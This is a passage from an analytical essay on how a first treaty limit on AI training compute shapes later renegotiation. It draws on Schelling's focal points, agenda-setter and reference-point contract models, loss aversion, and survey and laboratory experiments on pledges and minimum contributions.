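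Under this prediction, a first limit may or may not hold back later rounds, depending on where the other prominent numbers lie. Suppose the limit is 10^24, one government wants the lowest ceiling it can get, and the other would gladly lower it as far as 4 × 10^23 but no further. The next power of ten down, 10^23, is out of reach. The two may leave the limit at 10^24, although both would prefer a lower one, because they cannot settle on any of the unremarkable figures within reach. They might still agree on 5 × 10^23, because it is half the old limit. If the second government would go down to 8 × 10^22, then 10^23 would be within reach, and a tenfold cut would be easier to agree on than a twofold one.

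Negotiators can change a limit in small steps more easily when a formula stands out instead of a number. If they agree on a schedule of yearly cuts, they do not have to defend each irregular number it produces. Schelling also recommended dividing a large commitment into a series of small ones when the parties distrust each other. The prediction therefore applies only to rounds in which delegations bargain afresh over the number, and it would be wrong if those rounds regularly produced small, irregular changes.

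### What happens when experimenters add a conflict of interest

Researchers have confirmed Schelling's informal findings many times for games in which the players want the same thing. A review, *Focal points in experimental bargaining games*, traces the replications back to Judith Mehta and her colleagues in 1994. Treaty negotiators, however, rarely want the same thing, and the evidence supports the theory less well when interests differ.

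Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, compared games with equal and unequal prizes. In one game, participants imagined that they and a University of Chicago student each had to choose a Chicago skyscraper to go to. When the prizes were equal, players often matched by choosing the option whose name stood out. When a match gave one player even slightly more than the other, the name had much less effect, and many pairs failed to match.

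*The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* reports that the failures to coordinate changed with the size of the payoff difference in ways that fit what economists call level-k thinking. A level-k player reasons only a few steps ahead and expects the other to stop one step sooner. In heads or tails, for instance, two naive players might each choose the side that pays them $3 and fail to match. Two players who each expect a naive opponent would both choose the side the other prefers, and also fail to match.

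*Stake size and the power of focal points in coordination games* reports experiments in which higher stakes led more players to choose the prominent option when the prizes were equal. When the prizes were unequal, the stakes made no difference, and matching rates were close to those of the mixed equilibrium, in which each player randomises so that the other has no reason to prefer either option. In Schelling's game, this equilibrium has each player choosing the side that favours them 60 percent of the time. Pairs then match 48 percent of the time, slightly less often than if they tossed coins.

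Games that look more like bargaining give the theory more support. In Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues' *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems* (2013), each player claimed part of a stock of valuable objects, without communicating, instead of picking one of a few ready-made outcomes. The display linked particular objects to particular players in ways that had no effect on the prizes. These cues acted as powerful focal points, and players wasted less of the available money when the display included them. But in Isoni and colleagues' *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining* (2019), players knew only their own payoffs. They could not use this information to coordinate but failed to ignore it, and the cues had only small effects on their success.

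The most relevant experiment for treaties is Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues' *Efficiency, Equality, and Labeling* (2014), because it allowed communication. Pairs had 90 seconds to divide discs worth money by claiming them on a shared screen. If both players still claimed the same disc at the end, neither received anything. Some layouts placed the more valuable discs nearer to one player, though the rules stayed the same. The American Economic Association calls the results mixed. Many games turned into standoffs over the most valuable disc until one player gave way just before the deadline. In one lopsided layout, the favoured player earned 10 percent more on average over 72 matches. Isoni and colleagues also found a strong tendency toward efficient agreements, in which no money went unclaimed.

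A 10 percent advantage is far from decisive. On this evidence, an old limit would tilt the outcome toward its supporters, but it might fail to prevent a standoff between governments with strongly opposed interests. In these experiments, however, options stood out because of a layout or a name that the players had just seen. Crawford and colleagues note that Schelling also discussed focal points that arise from precedents in a shared history, and an old treaty limit is one of those. Delegations that have worked with a number for years may have firmer expectations about it than strangers have about a disc, though none of these experiments measured the difference.

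### Prominent numbers in diplomacy

Negotiators of the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests had to decide how many of the 51 members of its executive council must vote for an inspection of a suspicious site. The United States wanted inspections to be easy to obtain and insisted on a simple majority, or 26 votes, while China wanted protection from them and insisted on two thirds, or 34. China eventually offered three fifths, or 31, and the final text requires at least 30. The earlier numbers all stood for familiar fractions, but 30 is a round number exactly halfway between 26 and 34. Nothing about inspections makes 30 a better threshold than 29. The result fits Schelling's theory, though a compromise between two equally stubborn sides would also have produced 30.

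In South Africa's talks on a new constitution, the governing National Party wanted a 75 percent majority for one important decision, and the African National Congress proposed 66 percent. The National Party came down to 70, close to the midpoint, but the Congress refused, and they settled on 66. Although 70 was a round number, the talks did not stop there. The Congress may have prevailed simply because it was the stronger party.

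A case from trade policy is harder to reconcile with the keep-or-jump prediction. An earlier agreement between the United States and Canada had set a 50 percent threshold in its rules on which cars counted as locally made. In the 1992 talks on a wider agreement with Mexico, Canada would accept up to 60 percent and the United States asked for 65. The Canadians could not be seen to give in, and the negotiators settled on 62.5. This was not the old number, and nobody would have thought of it in advance. It stands out only as the midpoint of the last two positions, and a theory that counts midpoints as prominent will rarely be wrong. Proposing a midpoint also may not end the bargaining, because the other side can treat it as the new opening position and ask to split the remaining difference.

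The width of the territorial sea, the strip of water a coastal country controls, offers a better test because the argument lasted for decades. The old standard was three miles, which its defenders justified by the range of a cannon. At a conference in 1930, Britain still wanted three miles for everyone, although guns had long been able to fire farther. France claimed six miles, and Russia claimed twelve. A proposal for six miles of territorial sea and six more of fishing rights failed by one vote in 1960, and the 1982 convention allowed twelve. The rival positions were mostly whole numbers that some country already claimed, and the limit rose by a large step. Three miles had also stopped being the accepted standard before the parties agreed on a replacement, and several Middle Eastern countries claimed twelve miles on their own after a conference in 1958 failed.

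A country that dislikes a precedent can also attack it directly. In 1942, Ecuador and Peru signed a protocol that fixed about 95 percent of their border, under which Ecuador lost some 5,000 square miles. Aerial photographs taken in 1946 suggested that the protocol had underestimated the size of a river basin in the disputed area. In 1960, Ecuador declared the protocol void and pointed to the river as a better guide to the border. It later compared its case with those of Argentina and Venezuela, which had rejected arbitration awards, so that its refusal would seem to follow a precedent. A government that wanted to move a compute limit could similarly use new measurements to discredit 10^24 and offer a number that other governments already recognise.

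## Renegotiation: the existing limit as fallback and as reference point

A government that convinces everyone that 10^24 is a poor limit is still bound by it until the others agree to a new one. The old limit is therefore the fallback during renegotiation, and it may also be the reference point from which the parties measure their losses. These two effects are hard to separate in a treaty's history because the same number serves as both. Economists have separated them in models and laboratory experiments.

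### How a bad fallback helps the proposer

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies local referendums on public spending. An official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget, and residents can only vote yes or no. If a majority votes no, a fallback set by law applies, such as zero spending or last year's budget. Romer and Rosenthal assume that the proposer, whom they call the agenda setter, wants the largest budget that will pass.

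Suppose the voter who decides the outcome would like to spend $100 per resident and dislikes a budget above that amount as much as one equally far below it. She will accept anything up to $140 if the fallback is $60, and anything up to $200 if the fallback is zero. She accepts a larger budget when the fallback is worse, although her wishes have not changed.

In their model, the approved budget falls as the fallback rises, until the fallback reaches what the median voter wants. Beyond that point, the setter can get no more than the fallback. Romer and Rosenthal conclude, paradoxically, that most voters may be better off if officials can levy some taxes without asking them, because this removes the threat of having no schools. They were also sceptical of a bill before Congress that would have made federal programmes seek new funding authority at least every five years, which its supporters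 hoped would weed out outdated programmes. They argued that Congress would be unwilling to let most important budgets fall to zero, so the agencies that wrote the proposals might end up with more money.

Oregon later tested the effect of changing the fallback. Before 1987, when voters rejected a school budget, the fallback was often zero or very low. From 1987 to 1990 it was at least the previous year's spending in dollars. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that this safety net sharply limited school districts' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. The study covers only one state and one kind of vote.

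### Three governments and two rounds

The same reasoning applies when governments renegotiate a compute ceiling by unanimity. Limits are given here as base-10 logarithms, so 26 means 10^26 operations. Suppose three governments prefer ceilings of 25, 26 and 27, and each judges a limit by its distance from the one it prefers. They treat having no limit as equivalent to a limit of 28. One government makes a single proposal, which passes only if the other two like it at least as much as the fallback.

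In the first round the fallback is 28. The strictest government wants 25, but the least strict government prefers 27. Because 28 is only one step from 27, the least strict government will accept nothing below 26. The strictest government therefore proposes 26, and the others accept.

Then concern about AI rises, perhaps after an accident, and each government's preferred ceiling falls by 1.5 steps, or about thirtyfold. The governments now prefer 23.5, 24.5 and 25.5, and the strictest proposes again. The existing ceiling of 26 is only half a step above what the least strict government now wants, so that government will accept nothing more than half a step below its preference. The strictest government therefore gets a ceiling of 25.

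If the first ceiling had been 27, the least strict government would be 1.5 steps from its preference and would accept any limit down to 24. In general, a government that prefers *p* and faces a looser fallback *q* accepts limits down to 2*p* − *q*. If the first ceiling had lapsed, the fallback would be 28 again, and the least strict government would accept any limit down to 23. The strictest government could then propose its preferred limit of 23.5.

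If the least strict government makes the proposal instead, it proposes its own preference of 25.5. The other two accept, because 25.5 is closer to what they want than 26, 27 or 28.

The table gives the second-round result for each fallback. The last column covers the opposite change, in which concern eases and the governments' original preferences rise by one step, to 26, 27 and 28.

| If the second round fails | Concern rises, strictest proposes | Concern rises, middle proposes | Concern rises, least strict proposes | Concern eases, anyone proposes |
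|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 stays in force | 25 | 25 | 25.5 | 26 |
| 27 stays in force | 24 | 24.5 | 25.5 | 27 |
| No limit (28) | 23.5 | 24.5 | 25.5 | 28 |

When the strictest government proposes, a first ceiling ten times stricter leads to a second one ten times looser. After the accident, the least strict government will accept a severe cut to get away from a ceiling of 27, but it finds 26 tolerable and will accept only a smaller cut. In this example, the first limit does hold back later tightening, and a stricter one holds it back more.

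If concern rose, an even stricter first ceiling of 25 would not change in the second round, because the least strict government would veto any cut and the strictest would veto any increase. A treaty that started at 26 would also end at 25, but its first ceiling would look like a baseline for tightening, while the ceiling that started at 25 would look stuck.

The last column shows the risk of letting a limit expire. If concern eases, the least strict government is content to have no limit, so nothing replaces the expired one. A permanent ceiling of 26 stays in place, because the strictest government vetoes any increase although the other two want one. An expiry date therefore helps the strictest government if concern grows but hurts it if concern eases.

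### What the example leaves out

The most serious omission is the harm done between the two rounds. With a first ceiling of 27, developers could spend those years training models with ten times the computation that a ceiling of 26 allows. If both periods count equally, the strictest government does no better with the looser start. With 26 and then 25, it is one step from its preferred ceiling in the first period and 1.5 steps in the second. With 27 and then 24, it is two steps away and then half a step, so the total is 2.5 either way. If a model trained in the first period could do damage that no later treaty would undo, the stricter start is better.

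The least strict government may also anticipate the second round. If it expected concern to rise, it would resist an expiry date from the start, because expiry would leave it with a ceiling of 23.5 instead of 25.

Like Romer and Rosenthal's model, the example assumes that the proposer knows exactly what the others will accept. Suppose the ceiling has lapsed and the strictest government proposes 23.5, believing that the least strict government prefers 25.5 when it actually prefers 26. The least strict government would then accept nothing below 24, so the proposal fails and there is no limit. With a ceiling of 26 in force, a proposal that was too strict would also fail, but the ceiling would remain, so the mistake would do less harm.

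Diplomats also rarely let one government make a single final proposal. If all three can make proposals, the fallback determines the range of possible results, and the governments' bargaining strength determines where in that range the result falls. While the ceiling of 26 is in force, the least strict government refuses any limit below 25. If the ceiling has lapsed, it refuses only limits below 23. A worse fallback makes a large cut possible, but the other governments still have to bargain for it.

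The initial fallback may not constrain a proposer who can make repeated proposals. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models an agenda setter who makes one proposal after another, adapting each to the result of the previous vote. She obtains her favourite outcome whatever the initial fallback was, if preferences meet a condition that holds when there are many possible policies. This cannot work in the example, where every government has a veto. A government can keep the old limit by refusing every proposal, so no sequence of proposals can leave it worse off.

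The outcome therefore depends heavily on the voting rule. If two of the three governments could change the ceiling and bind the third, the strictest could lower it from 26 straight to 23.5 with the consent of the middle government, which would accept anything down to 23. The old ceiling would not limit the change. But if concern eased, the two less strict governments could also raise the ceiling without the strictest government's consent. Treaties usually bind only those who agree to them, so an AI agreement would be closer to the unanimity case, at least among governments whose participation the others need.

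### Why an old agreement can feel like an entitlement

The results so far do not depend on how governments feel about the old limit. Hart and Moore (2008), in *Contracts as Reference Points*, argue that a contract also determines what the parties think they are entitled to. A court can make a caterer deliver the food for a wedding, but it cannot make her take care over the cake or talk through the host's last-minute worries. Hart and Moore assume that people do such things willingly when they get what they feel entitled to, and hold back, or "shade", when they do not.

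In Hart and Moore's model, each party feels entitled to the best outcome the contract allows. Suppose a contract lets a host decide on the day to pay his caterer anything from $9,000 to $10,000, and he pays $9,000. The caterer feels $1,000 short. If she responds with worse service, reducing its value to the host by 50 cents for each dollar she feels short, he loses $500, half of what he saved. Had the contract fixed the fee at $9,000, she would have had no grievance, because it allowed nothing better. But a fixed fee cannot adjust if food prices rise, so the parties have to trade flexibility against resentment.

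A treaty could create the same problem by letting a technical body set the ceiling anywhere between 10^23 and 10^24. Governments with large AI developers would feel entitled to 10^24, while governments that feared those developers would feel entitled to 10^23. The disappointed side could then answer inspectors slowly and report only what the text required. Naming a single number avoids this, but makes the limit harder to adapt.

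Hart and Moore called their behavioural assumptions strong and acknowledged that no single experiment supported them precisely. They also assumed that the parties write the contract under competition, which makes its terms easier to accept. A wedding host can choose among many caterers six months ahead, but governments negotiating a compute limit can't replace the United States or China with another country that has an equivalent AI industry.

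### How loss aversion raises the price of change

Herweg and Schmidt (2013), in *Loss Aversion and Inefficient Renegotiation*, need neither shading nor competition to explain why old contracts persist. They assume that each party compares a proposed change with the old contract, and that a loss of size *L* feels like a loss of (1 + λ)*L*, where λ is greater than zero. If λ is 1, losses count double. In the simplest case, a party consents only if

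gains ≥ (1 + λ) × losses,

with both measured from the old contract. Each party counts money separately from everything else, so a buyer who pays more for something better feels the higher price as a loss.

When one side has to compensate the other, loss aversion affects both sides. Suppose that cutting the ceiling from 10^24 to 10^23 is worth $30 billion to one government and costs another $10 billion. Without loss aversion, any payment between $10 billion and $30 billion would leave both better off. If λ is 1, losses feel twice as large, so the second government feels its cost as $20 billion and demands at least that much. The first government would feel a $20 billion payment as a loss of $40 billion, which is more than the $30 billion it would gain. The ceiling therefore stays at 10^24, even though the fallback is the same as without loss aversion.

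In general, the benefit has to be at least (1 + λ)² times the cost. Herweg and Schmidt cite experiments that compare what people demand to give up an object, typically a coffee mug, with what others would pay for it. The results imply a λ of about 0.6 to 1.6, so the benefit would need to be 2.6 to 7 times the cost. It is unclear whether officials negotiating for a country feel losses as strongly as students giving up mugs do.

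Herweg and Schmidt also show that parties who renegotiate can still fall short of the best outcome. In one of their examples, a buyer and a seller have agreed on one unit of a good because they expected that to be the best amount. With λ at 1, they keep the old contract if the best amount turns out to be anywhere between a quarter of a unit and four units. If it turns out to be eight, they move only to two.

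Loss aversion, like focal points, keeps an agreed limit unchanged for a while as conditions change. When the limit does move, loss aversion favours a small step that falls short of what the new conditions call for, while focal points favour a jump. The size of the move is therefore better evidence for distinguishing the two theories than a long period without change, which is compatible with both.

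Parties who expect conditions to change a lot may therefore do better to wait than to sign a long-term contract. Herweg and Schmidt think this advice suits markets with many alternative partners, where waiting is safe. It applies less when partners are hard to replace, as they are in AI treaties.

### An experiment that held the fallback fixed

*Reference Points in Renegotiations* (Bartling and Schmidt, 2012) tested whether an old contract matters beyond its role as fallback. Students in Munich played buyers and sellers of a good that was worth 100 points to the buyer if delivered on the right day and 50 on any other. When they made the contract, nobody knew which day would be right. Wednesday had a 40 percent chance, and the other four weekdays had 15 percent each. The seller therefore named a price for delivery on Wednesday, which would cost the seller 20 points, and the buyer could accept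 or refuse.

If another day turned out to be right, the buyer could ask for a change, and the seller could demand a markup on the agreed price. Delivering on the new day cost between 0 and 40 points, with an average of 20. If the buyer refused the markup, the good still arrived on Wednesday at the old price. Changing the day raised the buyer's value by 50 points, so a purely self-interested buyer would accept a markup of 49.

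Bartling and Schmidt's control group bargained without having made a contract. Each control pair had the fallback created by a matching pair's contract. For example, if a contract pair had agreed on a price of 60, failing to renegotiate would leave the seller with 40 points and the buyer with a loss of 10. The matching control pair received the same payoffs if their talks failed. Both pairs had the same choices and could earn the same amounts, so any difference in behaviour had to come from having made the contract.

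Bartling and Schmidt compared 276 renegotiations with 276 matching negotiations. Sellers with a contract asked for an average markup of 14.9 points, and sellers without one asked for 27.0, so the contract reduced the markup by about 45 percent. Sellers with a contract changed the day without charging extra in 21 percent of cases, compared with 9 percent in the control group. Almost all of them did so when the new day cost them no more than Wednesday would have.

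Buyers behaved differently too, and were more likely to refuse a given markup if it came on top of an agreed price. For markups of 25 or less, buyers with a contract refused 10 of 171 and buyers without one refused 1 of 77. Because sellers with a contract asked for less, the two groups reached agreement about equally often.

Anchoring on the old price explains little of this difference, since the control sellers also had a starting price at which they could deliver. A more serious concern is that buyers had refused the greediest first offers, so some of the most aggressive sellers may never have reached the renegotiation. To check this, Bartling and Schmidt discarded the highest 12 percent of markups in the control group, and the average was still 24.3. Each condition had only 46 participants, in three groups that did not mix, so the exact size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

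The old contract did not prevent useful change in this experiment. Buyers and sellers moved the delivery day in most cases because both could gain from it, but the price was harder to change. A compute ceiling has features of both. Lowering it might make everyone safer, as a better delivery day makes a trade more valuable, but it would also burden some governments more than others, and they would argue over that burden as buyers and sellers argue over price.

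### What happened when the first price was low

In two further conditions, Bartling and Schmidt made two sellers compete for each contract. The price rose from zero by one point per second, and the first seller to stop it won the right to sell at that price. Competition pushed the first price far down. When another day turned out to be right, the buyer could again deal only with the winning seller.

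| How the first price arose | Average first price | Average markup with a contract | Average markup without a contract, same fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One seller named it | 64.3 | 14.9 | 27.0 |
| Two sellers competed | 24.8 | 35.6 | 40.0 |

Sellers who had accepted a low price asked for more than twice the markup once the buyer needed something from them. On average, the first price and the markup added up to about 60 points, the price at which a buyer and a seller with the usual cost of 20 earn the same. Bartling and Schmidt found that competition itself made no measurable difference once they accounted for the markup that would equalise earnings, so sellers' desire for an equal result explained almost all of its effect.

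Sellers in the control group, who had no contract but an equally poor fallback, asked for even more, 40.0 points. The sellers were therefore making up for an unequal position whether or not they had agreed to it, and having agreed to it restrained them slightly. This does not fit Herweg and Schmidt's model, in which the change in price does not depend on how high the old price was. Loss aversion can explain why buyers resist a markup, but something like fairness is needed to explain why sellers who had done badly demanded so much more.

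Hart and Moore had expected an old contract to have more influence if it arose from competition. Bartling and Schmidt found no sign of this, and if anything the effect was smaller. An earlier experiment, *Contracts as Reference Points* (Hart, Fehr and Zehnder, 2011), had suggested that competition makes a contract's terms more legitimate, so people mainly resent choices made within those terms. The two findings may be compatible, because sellers might accept a low price as fair for the trade they agreed to and still use a new request to improve their position.

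### Informal promises and one-sided revisions

Governments often accompany a treaty with non-binding statements, such as a declaration that they intend to cut the limit at the next review. Fehr, Hart and Zehnder studied a similar situation in *How Do Informal Agreements and Revision Shape Contractual Reference Points?* Buyers chose between a contract with a fixed price and one with a price range, and two sellers competed for it. The seller's production cost was then drawn at random, with an 80 percent chance of 20 points and a 20 percent chance of 80 points. Under a range, the buyer then picked the final price. The seller could respond by delivering lower quality, which cost the seller 5 points and the buyer 40.

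Low prices led to more of this retaliation under a range than under a fixed price, as Hart and Moore had predicted. Retaliation fell only moderately when buyers could announce in advance what they intended to pay. Contracts with a range were still no more profitable on average than fixed prices, even though a fixed price made trade impossible when costs were high. An earlier version of the study, *How Do Informal Agreements and Renegotiation Shape Contractual Reference Points?* (2011), also reports that retaliation was considerably higher when buyers paid less than they had announced. Buyers who announced nothing fared about as well as those who announced a low price and kept to it.

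If governments react in the same way, a promise to tighten later is useful only to a government that expects to keep it. A government with large developers might obtain a loose ceiling by promising to accept a cut in three years, and then refuse the cut. The other governments may feel more cheated than if it had promised nothing, and have less reason to cooperate on the rest of the treaty.

In another condition, buyers could replace the contract with a new one at any time, without the seller's consent. The original contract still served as a reference point, although Fehr and colleagues had thought this least likely when one side could freely discard the contract. When costs were low and buyers kept to the fixed price, sellers retaliated no more often than when revision was impossible. When costs were high, buyers could raise the price to make trade possible, and sellers mostly responded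 well. But when buyers revised the contract merely to pay less, retaliation rose sharply.

Buyers earned the most when they agreed on a fixed price and revised it when necessary, rather than agreeing on a range in advance. For a treaty, this favours one clear ceiling that the parties renegotiate when evidence changes over a ceiling that officials may adjust within a band. A government that proposes a change because new tests have shown a danger gives the others less cause for resentment than one that proposes it because its own companies have fallen behind.

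### Tightening, loosening and lopsided first deals

As a fallback, an old limit obstructs tightening only if a government whose consent is needed is content to keep it. This obstacle can disappear quickly if that government becomes more worried, because keeping the old limit is then a bad outcome for it too. As a reference point, the old limit still obstructs tightening even then. A government may agree that a limit of 10^24 has become dangerous and still want far more compensation for a cut than it would lose from the cut. The other governments may resent compensating it for a lower limit that they think the treaty should already have given them.

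Both effects also make a limit harder to loosen. This protection is most useful if concern about AI fades, but the veto that provides it also lets a party block a stricter limit if concern grows. A government that wants strict limits therefore has to judge whether concern is more likely to fade or grow before it chooses between a permanent ceiling and one that expires.

Expiry is also one of the few occasions outside a laboratory when a limit's effect as a fallback can be separated from its effect as a reference point. A limit stops being the fallback as soon as it lapses. If delegations then negotiate as though it still applied and treat higher numbers as concessions, its legal force cannot be the reason. They may be using it as a reference point, an anchor or a focal point. If their proposals move freely as soon as it expires, the limit had constrained them mainly through its legal force.

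A first deal that one side finds lopsided is less stable than the loss-aversion model suggests. Suppose governments with few AI developers accept a ceiling of 10^27, which they consider far too loose, because they want the United States and China to sign something. The evidence from Munich suggests that they would ask for a large cut from that ceiling once the others needed their consent, for instance to extend the treaty or admit new members. Similarly, a government with large developers that accepted 10^23 under pressure after an accident would try to win back what it had lost when it next had the chance.

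The sellers in Munich could recover their losses because the buyers needed a new delivery day that only the sellers could grant. A government that has nothing the others need is in a weaker position, but it can still shade by giving inspectors only the minimum information and doing nothing to help enforce the limit abroad.

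## How a first commitment changes what the public and the parties count as enough

Most voters have no opinion on how many computing operations are safe, but they can more easily judge whether their government is keeping its word. A treaty limit therefore becomes a reference point for people who had no part in the talks. Once a government has signed a limit of 10^24 operations, its opponents can attack a law that allows 10^25 as a broken promise. But the government can also defend a law that allows 10^24 as everything the country agreed to do, even if a stricter law would be wiser.

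Tingley and Tomz (2020), in *International commitments and domestic opinion*, propose that citizens judge a policy by how far it is from what they want and from what their government has promised. A promise could matter even without penalties, because people may think it wrong to break one or worry about their country's reputation. They tested this with the Paris Agreement of 2015, under which each country sets its own target for cutting emissions and faces no legal or economic penalty for missing it. These national targets make it clear which countries have fallen short, unlike a shared goal such as keeping warming below two degrees.

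### Asking Americans about a climate pledge

In the first of their three survey experiments, 2,230 Americans read about an imagined future. In one version, the United States joined the agreement in 2021 and pledged to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 25 percent within ten years. In the other, it refused to join. Participants then compared three policies, two at a time: a 25 percent cut that would add $32 a month to household energy costs, a 10 percent cut that would add $10, and no new laws. Those who had read about the pledge also saw whether each policy would honour or violate it.

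The pledge raised support for the 25 percent cut over no action from 64 to 78 percent. Its effect was twice as large when the alternative was the cheaper 10 percent cut, with support for the larger cut rising from 36 to 65 percent. It made almost no difference to the choice between a 10 percent cut and no action (74 and 75 percent), both of which would have broken the promise. Among Republicans, support for the 25 percent cut over no action rose from 46 to 66 percent, a bigger increase than among Democrats, who started at 76 percent. Telling half of the participants that the agreement had no penalties did not change the results.

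The second experiment, with 1,574 people, changed only the price of the 25 percent cut, to $16, $64 or $128 a month. When the alternative was no action, the pledge raised support for the 25 percent cut by 14 or 15 points at every price. When the alternative was a 10 percent cut, it raised support by 24 to 36 points, but it turned a minority into a majority only at $32 and $64. At $16, 53 percent already wanted the larger cut without a pledge. The pledge made people willing to pay more, but at $128 only 45 percent wanted the larger cut even with the pledge.

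### Promising too little or too much

In the third experiment, 1,248 people read about a pledge of either 10 or 30 percent. The policies and prices were the same as in the first experiment. The table combines the two experiments and gives the percentage of participants who preferred the policy named first.

| US pledge | 25% cut over no action | 25% cut over 10% cut | 10% cut over no action |
|---|---|---|---|
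| None | 64 | 36 | 74 |
| 10% | 76 | 28 | 84 |
| 25% | 78 | 65 | 75 |
| 30% | 69 | 57 | 71 |

After a 10 percent pledge, 28 percent preferred the larger cut to the smaller one, eight points fewer than with no pledge. Both cuts met the pledge, so the cheaper one looked good enough. Tingley and Tomz call this underpledging, and conclude that a modest pledge may be worse than none for a government that wants public support for deep cuts.

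That conclusion depends on the alternative. The 10 percent pledge reduced support for the 25 percent cut when the alternative was a modest policy, but when the alternative was no action, it raised support for the cut by 12 points, almost as much as the 25 percent pledge did. If a country has signed a ceiling of 10^24 and its parliament is debating a national limit of 10^23, opponents who want no law at all would have to explain why the country should ignore the treaty. Opponents who propose a national limit of 10^24 would have an easier case, since their law would also meet the country's obligations.

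Tingley and Tomz also warn against overpledging. With a 30 percent pledge, neither cut met the target, and support for the 25 percent cut was eight or nine points lower than with a 25 percent pledge. It was still higher than with no pledge, by five points when the alternative was no action and by 21 when it was the smaller cut. In these figures, overpledging lost the government part of the support a well-chosen target would have gained, but did little other harm. But 30 percent was only slightly above the larger cut, and a pledge of 60 percent might have done more damage.

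The table also suggests that people cared both about whether a cut met the pledged target and about how close it came. The larger cut was 15 points closer than the smaller one to either the 25 or the 30 percent target, so if only distance mattered, both pledges should have produced the same support for it. Instead, support was 65 percent under the 25 percent pledge, which the larger cut met, and 57 percent under the 30 percent pledge, which both cuts missed. If only meeting the target mattered, the 30 percent pledge should have left support at the no-pledge level of 36 percent.

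Everyone in the third experiment read about a pledge, so the comparisons with no pledge rely on people from the first experiment. The difference between 28 percent after the low pledge and 57 percent after the high one is more reliable, because Tingley and Tomz randomly assigned those pledges within the same experiment.

### Who points out a shortfall

Outside a survey, no researcher tells voters which policies would break a promise, but foreign governments can. *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance* (Tingley and Tomz, 2022) studied what happens when they do. In its first experiment, all 2,884 American participants read that the United States had pledged to cut emissions by 25 percent. Each participant then read that the country had done nothing, cut emissions by 5 percent, or kept its promise. Half also read that many countries said the United States should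 be ashamed of itself.

Without foreign criticism, 17 percent of respondents approved of doing nothing, 64 percent approved of the 5 percent cut and 73 percent approved of keeping the promise. Making a fifth of the promised effort therefore raised approval by 47 points, compared with 56 points for keeping the promise in full. Criticism reduced approval of the 5 percent cut to 42 percent but hardly changed approval of doing nothing or keeping the promise. In a follow-up where the government apologised and promised to do more, the loss of approval for the 5 percent cut fell from 22 points to 8.

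The pledge may have had a stronger effect in the earlier surveys because participants there had to choose between policies, and the descriptions stated which ones broke the pledge. Here they rated a single policy, and only the foreign critics mentioned the broken promise. Voters probably need to be told about violations even more with a compute limit, since few would notice by themselves that a national law leaves out computation that the treaty counts. They would make little use of a first limit to judge their own government unless inspectors, journalists or other governments said publicly when the country had missed it.

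### When a minimum makes generous people give less

A commitment may also change how much people do themselves. Abraham, Glejtková and Krčál (2025), in *The hidden costs of imposing minimum contributions to a global public good*, tested this with 309 participants in the Czech city of Brno, mostly students of economics or business. Each had 1,000 crowns, about €40, and decided how much to give to a charity that buys European carbon dioxide permits and retires them so that nobody can use them. Participants could first give any amount, then decided again under a compulsory minimum of 100 crowns and under one of 300. A lottery put one in ten participants' choices into effect, and the members of each group of three would see one another's photographs and contributions at the end.

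The average contribution was 344 crowns without a minimum, 320 under the low minimum (7 percent lower), and 411 under the high one (20 percent higher). Under both minimums, people who had been giving more than the minimum reduced their contributions. Those who had been giving less raised theirs to the minimum, but mostly no further.

In half of the groups, a random draw decided which minimum would count. Multiplying the averages for these 150 people by the number in each category gives the totals.

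| Change in total contributions, in crowns | Minimum of 100 | Minimum of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| People who had given more than the minimum | −4,200 (102 people) | −2,000 (63 people) |
| Everyone else | +2,400 (48 people) | +13,300 (87 people) |
| All 150 | −1,800 | +11,300 |

Few people had been giving less than the low minimum, while many had been giving more and could cut back. The average gift fell from 439 to 398 crowns among the 102 generous givers, and from 552 to 521 among the 63 who had given more than 300.

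Abraham and colleagues suspect that the minimum made generous people too pessimistic about how much others would give. Under the low minimum, those who had given more than 100 crowns expected the average contribution of their two group members to fall by about 20 percent, from 420 to 333. The actual average in these groups fell by less than 4 percent. Under the high minimum, those who had given more than 300 expected a small fall, but the average rose from 321 to 396. People who expected less from others also gave less, with a correlation of 0.70 under the low minimum. As Abraham and colleagues acknowledge, the beliefs may not have caused the cuts, because someone who has decided to give less may assume that others will do the same.

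In the other half of the groups, members voted on which minimum to apply. The generous givers cut back about as much, ending at 396 crowns under the low minimum compared with 398 where chance decided. Treaty limits rest on consent, so this is a warning that a low limit may lead generous parties to do less even when they have agreed to it. However, participants decided how much to give before they knew the result of the vote, so none of them acted on a rule they knew their group had chosen.

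Some of the drop would probably have happened without the minimum, because participants always made the free choice first, and people who pick an unusually high number once tend to pick a lower one the next time. Abraham and colleagues checked this by having 45 new participants make the free choice twice. Among the 33 who first gave more than 100 crowns, 24 percent then gave less and 15 percent gave more. In the main experiment, the corresponding shares under the low minimum were 34 and 4 percent. The minimum seems to have discouraged generous people, but by less than the full drop in the averages.

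### Experiments in which minimums raised contributions

Earlier studies are more favourable to minimums. *Is there a hidden cost of imposing a minimum contribution level* (Kocher, Martinsson and colleagues, 2016) reports a public good game with 144 participants in Beijing. Each member of a group of four divided 20 tokens between a private account and a common pot. Each token in the pot paid 0.6 tokens to every member, so the group received 2.4 in total but the giver lost 0.4. A minimum of 7 tokens raised average contributions from 8.4 to 10.9. A minimum of 2 left them almost unchanged, at 7.7 compared with 7.6.

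Under the low minimum, players who had given more than 2 tokens without it cut their average contribution from 10.8 to 9.1, while those who had given 2 or fewer raised theirs to 4.5, well above what the rule required. Part of both changes may again be ordinary fluctuation, since Kocher and colleagues sorted players by a single earlier or later choice. In a second experiment with 96 participants, one randomly selected member of each group decided whether a minimum would apply. The drop among generous players was then small enough to be due to chance, and the high minimum raised the average contribution from 6.3 to 10.2.

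Kocher and colleagues suggest that minimums may act as signals, anchors or reference points, so that a low one reduces what generous people give. They add that contributions did not cluster at the minimum, although a simple reference-point effect would predict that they would. The shifts were gradual and affected people who gave far more than the minimum.

Other work also suggests that minimums can raise contributions. *Mandatory minimum contributions, heterogeneous endowments and voluntary public-good provision* reports that players with unequal endowments treated minimums as norms, which could raise average contributions. Abraham and colleagues mention two studies in which minimums of 25 and 30 percent slightly raised total contributions. They also describe a climate negotiation game in which groups that unanimously agreed on a minimum contributed more, even though it was not binding.

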